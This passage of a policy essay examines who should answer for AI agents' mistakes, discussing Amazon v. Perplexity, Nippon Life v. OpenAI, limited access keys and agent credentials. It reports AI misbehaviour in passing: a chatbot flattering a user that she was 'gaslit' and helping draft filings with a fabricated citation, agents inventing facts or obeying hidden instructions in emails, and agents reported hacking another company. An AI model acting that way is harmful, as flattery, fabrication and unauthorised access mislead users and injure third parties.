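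The brokers' technical design could be more useful to courts and clinics than the brokers' contracts. A court portal could issue a limited key that lets an agent fill in a claim but not sign or withdraw it. A clinic could let an agent request a renewal and send the health questions to Ruth's phone. In both cases the institution could see which steps the agent had taken, and Ruth could cancel the key without changing her password. Nobody would have to detect AI text or decide whether software can owe a duty. A determined user could still give the agent her full login, but most people would have little reason to if the limited key did what they needed.

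## Who should answer for the agent

Limited keys would prevent some, but not all, of the mistakes that Ruth's agent could make. The agent could still invent a written demand for the deposit, and the landlord could still pay a lawyer to respond to it. Somebody has to bear that cost, and it could be Ruth, the institution or firm that let the agent in, the provider that built it, or a licensed professional whom the law required to take responsibility for its work.

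More than one of them can be responsible for the same mistake. A court could make Ruth compensate the landlord, for example, and then let her recover the money from the provider if the software was at fault. The landlord wouldn't have to work out what went wrong inside the agent. But Ruth would have to win a claim against the provider, and its terms of service may not allow one, so she might recover very little.

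### The person who uses the agent

Ruth chose the agent, gave it the job and decided which accounts it could open. If she has to answer for what it does, she has a good reason to leave trade approvals on and to connect only the accounts it needs. The people she deals with also know who she is, whereas the landlord may never learn which company's model drafted the claim. Holding the user responsible needs the least new law, because the statutes on electronic transactions already tend to do so.

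A layperson can check only some of the agent's work, though. Ruth knows whether she wrote to the landlord on 14 June, how much she wanted to invest and whether she nearly fainted last week. She probably doesn't know whether the statute cited in her claim covers her kind of tenancy, or whether her tablets are safe to take with a new supplement, and reading the agent's work more slowly won't help her find out.

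A person who consults a chatbot might not recognise the right answer even if an expert has already given it to her. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes the allegations about Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a long-term disability claim with her employer's insurer in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer reminded her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT said she had. She then fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case. If the allegations are true, she had professional advice from someone who knew her case, but followed a chatbot that agreed with her instead.

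The law could hold users responsible only for what a layperson can check, and institutions could ask users to confirm those points. A court portal could show Ruth the sentence about 14 June and ask her to confirm it before accepting the claim. If she clicked "yes" without reading it, it would be fair to blame her. She would have a better excuse if the agent had misread a statute. The portal would have to limit the number of such questions, because someone who faces thirty of them will stop reading.

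A tenant who needs the $1,200 deposit back may still be unable to pay the landlord's legal bill, which could easily exceed the deposit. Nippon Life, the insurer in Dela Torre's case, is seeking $300,000 in compensation from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A former disability claimant would be unlikely to have that much money.

### The firm or institution that lets it in

The case for holding the admitting institution responsible is that it controls agents' access. Ruth's broker could hold any order from her agent that was ten times her usual size until she confirmed it. Building this check once would protect all the broker's customers, including those who had never thought about the risk. A broker also sees orders from many customers' agents, so it can notice when a hundred of them make the same odd trade on the same morning.

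Private firms are usually free to prohibit agents in their terms of use, block them technically and close the accounts of customers who keep using them. Public institutions have less freedom. A court can decide which electronic filings it accepts, but it must leave Ruth another way to bring her claim. A clinic can keep her agent out of its portal, but its doctors still owe her proper care.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

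The leading American case on this power concerns Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer. When a user sends the assistant to Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify Comet openly. It sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the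 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon calling Perplexity's conduct trespass and Perplexity calling Amazon's legal threats bullying.

Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can shut out another company even if users have voluntarily given that company their passwords. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge, barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The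 Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity was using the assistant as a tool to get in, and decided that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. It also decided that a tool, however advanced, can't be the person who "accesses" a computer. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

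Civil liberties groups welcomed the ruling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation. The digital rights group EFF complained that big companies too often use the hacking law to bully newcomers who offer helpful tools.

The decision is narrow. The court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open other claims, including torts. The result also depended on where the software ran. If Ruth's agent runs on its provider's servers and logs in to her accounts from there, the provider's computers do communicate with the broker's, and the older Facebook ruling may be the closer precedent. Ruth might not notice any difference between the two designs. Wilson Sonsini advises companies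 that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, so the ruling could influence how companies build agents as much as what agents do.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it, because the August ruling depended on what those servers did. There doesn't seem to be a ruling on the new complaint yet.

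Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a popup warning that access by an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison fits a company that runs an ordering business better than it fits a program on a customer's own laptop.

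The change to contract law moves some of the responsibility back to the user, because she is the one who agreed to Amazon's conditions. Amazon could close her account. To get damages from the provider, Amazon would need a further claim, such as that the provider had induced users to break their agreements.

Amazon has argued that it should be able to refuse agents, but that doesn't mean it accepts responsibility for the ones it admits. Robinhood and eToro let customers' agents in and disclaim almost everything the agents do. A fair rule might make firms that admit agents responsible only for what the firms control, such as whether their keys work as promised and whether they act on an obviously mistaken order. If the rule covered every mistake, the cheapest response would be to admit no agents, and customers who benefit from them would lose out. Under the narrower rule, the broker would be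 responsible if an agent traded with a key that Ruth had already cancelled, but not merely because the fund lost money.

### Agents that take the user's side

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would give firms much less power to refuse. They begin with large online platforms, which stand between buyers and sellers, take a cut from both, and collect data on everybody. They expect these companies, or AI companies that want to become platforms, to control most agents by default. Such an agent would have as much information about its user as a close friend does, and could use it to steer her towards the company's own products. If she switched to a rival, she would lose everything the agent had learned about her.

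Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and keeps her data on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare prices across shops or read a social media feed for her without the advertising. Platforms would have strong reasons to block it, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that competition regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents on the pages that people use, and perhaps make them offer a direct connection to properly authorised agents. They also want governments to fund open AI models and computing power, so that advocates don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they compete with.

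They wrote before Amazon sued Perplexity, but the dispute fits their argument well. Amazon complains, among other things, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which it sees as a worse experience for the customer. But avoiding the shop's own recommendations is a large part of an advocate's job. The Ninth Circuit had some sympathy with this side, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

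Kapoor and colleagues wrote about platforms, but their argument extends to public institutions. Schmitz and colleagues list the burdens that agents could lift from people who deal with government, such as working out whether they are eligible, finding documents, tracking deadlines and explaining the same problem to one official after another. They cite research showing that some governments tolerate these burdens, or deliberately keep them, because the burdens reduce the number of claims. A landlord with 300 flats already has staff or lawyers to deal with the court's forms. If the court restricted tenants' agents, it would mostly take help from the side that had the least. The imbalance would be worse if the court used AI itself.

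This argument has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues admit. Nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal to its user, companies that start with loyal agents may not keep them loyal, and earlier attempts to weaken the platforms have often failed. The current disputes also involve more than users and a platform. Muse belongs to Meta, one of the largest platforms in the world, so a rule that forced Amazon to admit every agent would help Meta as well as small competitors.

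Loyalty also doesn't protect the people on the other side. According to Nippon, the problem was that ChatGPT agreed too readily with Dela Torre. An advocate that pursues every claim its user wants to bring could be perfectly faithful and still cost other people a lot of money. So the advocate argument is a good reason for institutions not to ban outsiders' agents, and to apply any limits to large companies' agents as well, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes harm.

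### The provider

The provider can fix a mistake for all its users at once. If an agent tends to invent letters when a court form asks for a date, the provider can find the pattern and change the model, whereas each user can only watch for it. A large provider can also pay for the agent's mistakes and spread the cost across its subscribers. It may also be the only party with a full record of what the user asked and what the agent did.

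The most closely watched attempt to make a provider pay is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in the federal court in Chicago. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* says it is apparently one of the first cases to accuse an AI company directly of practising law without a licence. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint alleges that Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, then used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. Kalish reports more than 60 filings across Dela Torre's two suits, with one fabricated citation among them.

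Nippon also accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement and aiding an abuse of the legal process. It wants $10 million in punitive damages on top of the $300,000, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* reports that it wants an order permanently stopping ChatGPT from giving legal advice. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

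OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also says that the program produces text by predicting suitable words, and so can't have the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with a contract or abet an abuse. Kalish thinks these claims conflict, but they are compatible, since a legal textbook is also useful and has no intentions. It is harder to say whether the company that makes the tool should answer for it anyway.

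Nippon concentrates on that question in its reply. It argues that under ordinary product liability law a maker is responsible for its tool, regardless of what the tool knows. It also makes a more ambitious argument about intent, citing legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways that the law normally treats as signs of intent, and alleging that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because the company monitors conversations. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome.

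Nippon later cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which its agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is awkward for a company that calls its product a text predictor. But how agents behaved in one hacking incident is weak evidence of what happened in one woman's chats about her insurance. The product liability argument is better because it doesn't require a court to decide what goals a model has.

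The licensing claim is an odd fit too. Nippon relied on an older statute about unlicensed individuals instead of the Illinois law that has specifically barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the older statute limits who may represent a litigant "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The statute is therefore meant to protect the client, but the complaint here comes from her opponent rather than from her.

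A suit by a user who had relied on bad advice would fit that purpose better. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He can say that he was the person the advice was meant to help, but he would still have to show that it caused the delay.

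The strongest objection to making providers pay is that they would protect themselves by refusing to help. The order Nippon wants would end ChatGPT's legal advice for everyone, including a tenant with a good claim and no lawyer. A provider also can't know everything that matters. OpenAI, for example, has no record of whether Ruth wrote to her landlord. And if Ruth runs free software on her own computer, there may be no company that has logs or can pay.

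Narrower duties would meet part of this objection. The law could require a provider to make its agent ask Ruth before stating a fact about her that it hasn't found in her files, and to test the agent against hidden instructions in emails. It could also require the provider to keep logs and give her a copy if something goes wrong. None of these duties requires the provider to be right about the law. If the provider took these precautions and the agent still made a mistake, Ruth or the landlord would bear the loss, as they would if she had misread a library book.

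Legislators have mostly been considering narrower rules. When Nippon sued, New York lawmakers were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. The bill targets false claims to a licence, as does Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. It might not help Nippon, since nobody seems to allege that Dela Torre thought ChatGPT was a lawyer.

### A licensed human

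The last answer is to require a lawyer, adviser or doctor to approve what the agent does. Professionals can catch errors Ruth can't, such as the wrong statute or a dangerous supplement. They often carry insurance, and a regulator can take away their licence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI can produce documents that look sophisticated but contain significant errors, and that the risk is greater if no licensed lawyer reviews them. According to Nippon, a licensed lawyer told Dela Torre that her case was over.

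This is expensive for small matters. The Reddit user in Vermont paid a lawyer $150 just to polish AI-drafted papers, and the same fee would take an eighth of Ruth's $1,200 deposit. A lawyer who had to answer for the whole claim would need to read the lease, ask about the letter and charge for the risk, and could reasonably decide that such a small dispute wasn't worth taking.

Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, so a rule that an adviser must approve each of an agent's investments would in practice keep most people from using an agent and leave many without help. The rule would also protect professionals from competition, so some suspicion is reasonable when they propose it. Such monopolies have not always existed. Kalish notes that an 1842 law in New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law, and that Indiana's constitution of 1851 extended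 the right to every voter.

Human approval can also become a formality, as Public Citizen warned about doctors working under time pressure. The provider would then have someone else to blame, and the patient would be no safer.

Supporters can reply that a professional needn't approve everything. Utah plans to move from reviewing every renewal to checking samples, and something similar could work in law. An agent could draft Ruth's claim alone but need a lawyer's approval before dropping the case or signing a settlement, because she couldn't easily undo either. A legal aid organisation could also take responsibility for an agent that thousands of tenants use, and test it regularly instead of reading every claim. That would spread the cost, though the organisation would need enough insurance to cover an error that affected every tenant.

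### Prevention, payment and evidence

People who disagree about these answers often have different mistakes in mind. Ruth can most easily prevent the invented letter, because she knows at once that she didn't write it. Her broker is well placed to catch a $5,000 order from someone who usually spends $500. The provider is best placed to stop the agent from obeying hidden text in the landlord's email. A doctor or pharmacist is best placed to notice an interaction between two drugs. But whoever can prevent a mistake may be unable to pay for the harm or prove what happened.

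| Who answers | What they can cheaply prevent | Whether they can pay | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Errors about her own life and wishes; unnecessary access | Small losses only, in most cases | What she asked for, but often not what the agent did |
| Admitting firm or institution | Unusual amounts, actions outside the agent's permission | Usually | What arrived and when, but often not what the user wanted |
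| Provider | Faults that recur across many users | Yes if it is large; perhaps not if it is small or the software is free | Instructions and steps, if the agent runs on its servers and it keeps logs |
| Licensed human | Errors of professional judgment | Often, through insurance | Only what reaches them for review |

Some of the dispute is about facts nobody has established. The case for making providers pay would be much stronger if they could cheaply stop agents from inventing facts than if the only reliable method were to refuse legal questions. If most users read what an approval screen shows them, it would be fair to expect a lot of Ruth. Brokers could help show whether users do by publishing how often customers reject an order on that screen.

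The remaining disagreement is over whether landlords or tenants should lose out. A rule that makes users like Ruth pay would leave some landlords uncompensated, because many users have no money. Under provider liability or compulsory review, more landlords would get compensation, but some tenants would have no agent.

### Identifying the agent

Whoever a legislature decides to hold responsible, somebody has to be able to find out whether an agent was involved, whose it was and what it had permission to do. As Kapoor and colleagues write, "You cannot govern what you cannot identify." Drawing on earlier work by Alan Chan and others, they propose that agents carry credentials. These would certify that an agent meets minimum standards for operating by itself online, and describe the underlying system, its main abilities, the tools it can use and the kinds of action it can take. They would also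 include an identifier, probably anonymised, that links the agent's actions to a person or company who can be held to account.

A credential like this is harder to fake than the user-agent string that Amazon wanted from Perplexity. That string is a line of text, and any program can send one that identifies it as an ordinary browser. A credential can carry the issuer's digital signature, which a website can verify and an impostor can't forge without the issuer's secret key.

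Identifying the agent doesn't prove that Ruth sent it. She could prove she did by logging in to her clinic's portal herself and approving a limited key. The key would name the agent, list its permissions and expire after a month. If the agent passed part of the job to another program, that program would need a narrower key that traced back to the original.

Even a perfect key proves only what Ruth allowed the agent to do, such as file a claim. It can't show whether she told it about a letter on 14 June. Settling a dispute about the letter would still depend on the record of her instructions, which is a good reason to combine identifiers with a duty to keep logs.

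Identification would support each of the four answers differently. Ruth could show that her agent had exceeded its permission, and her broker could set lower limits for agents than for people. The landlord would learn which provider to sue. If the law required a licensed reviewer, the credential could name that person, and a court could reject a filing without a name.

It would also reveal things about Ruth. A shop that saw she used an expensive agent might guess that she could afford higher prices. A list of the agent's tools might show that it connects to a clinic's patient portal. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine her shopping, her court case and her prescriptions into one profile. Using a different identifier for each site would prevent most of that, but some trusted body would have to keep the list linking the identifiers to her and decide when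 to open it. People who report fraud would have particular reason to worry about who controlled that list.

Developers also have little reason to identify their agents if websites mainly respond by blocking them. Perplexity refused to identify Comet to a company that had already said it would not let Comet in. Kapoor and colleagues propose both limiting platforms' power to block agents and giving agents credentials. They suggest that a public body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could set the technical standards. The Mills Review similarly recommends building the foundations for finance that relies on agents. A court or clinic could start on a smaller scale by promising a working key to any agent that identifies itself, which would give Ruth a reason to use one that does.
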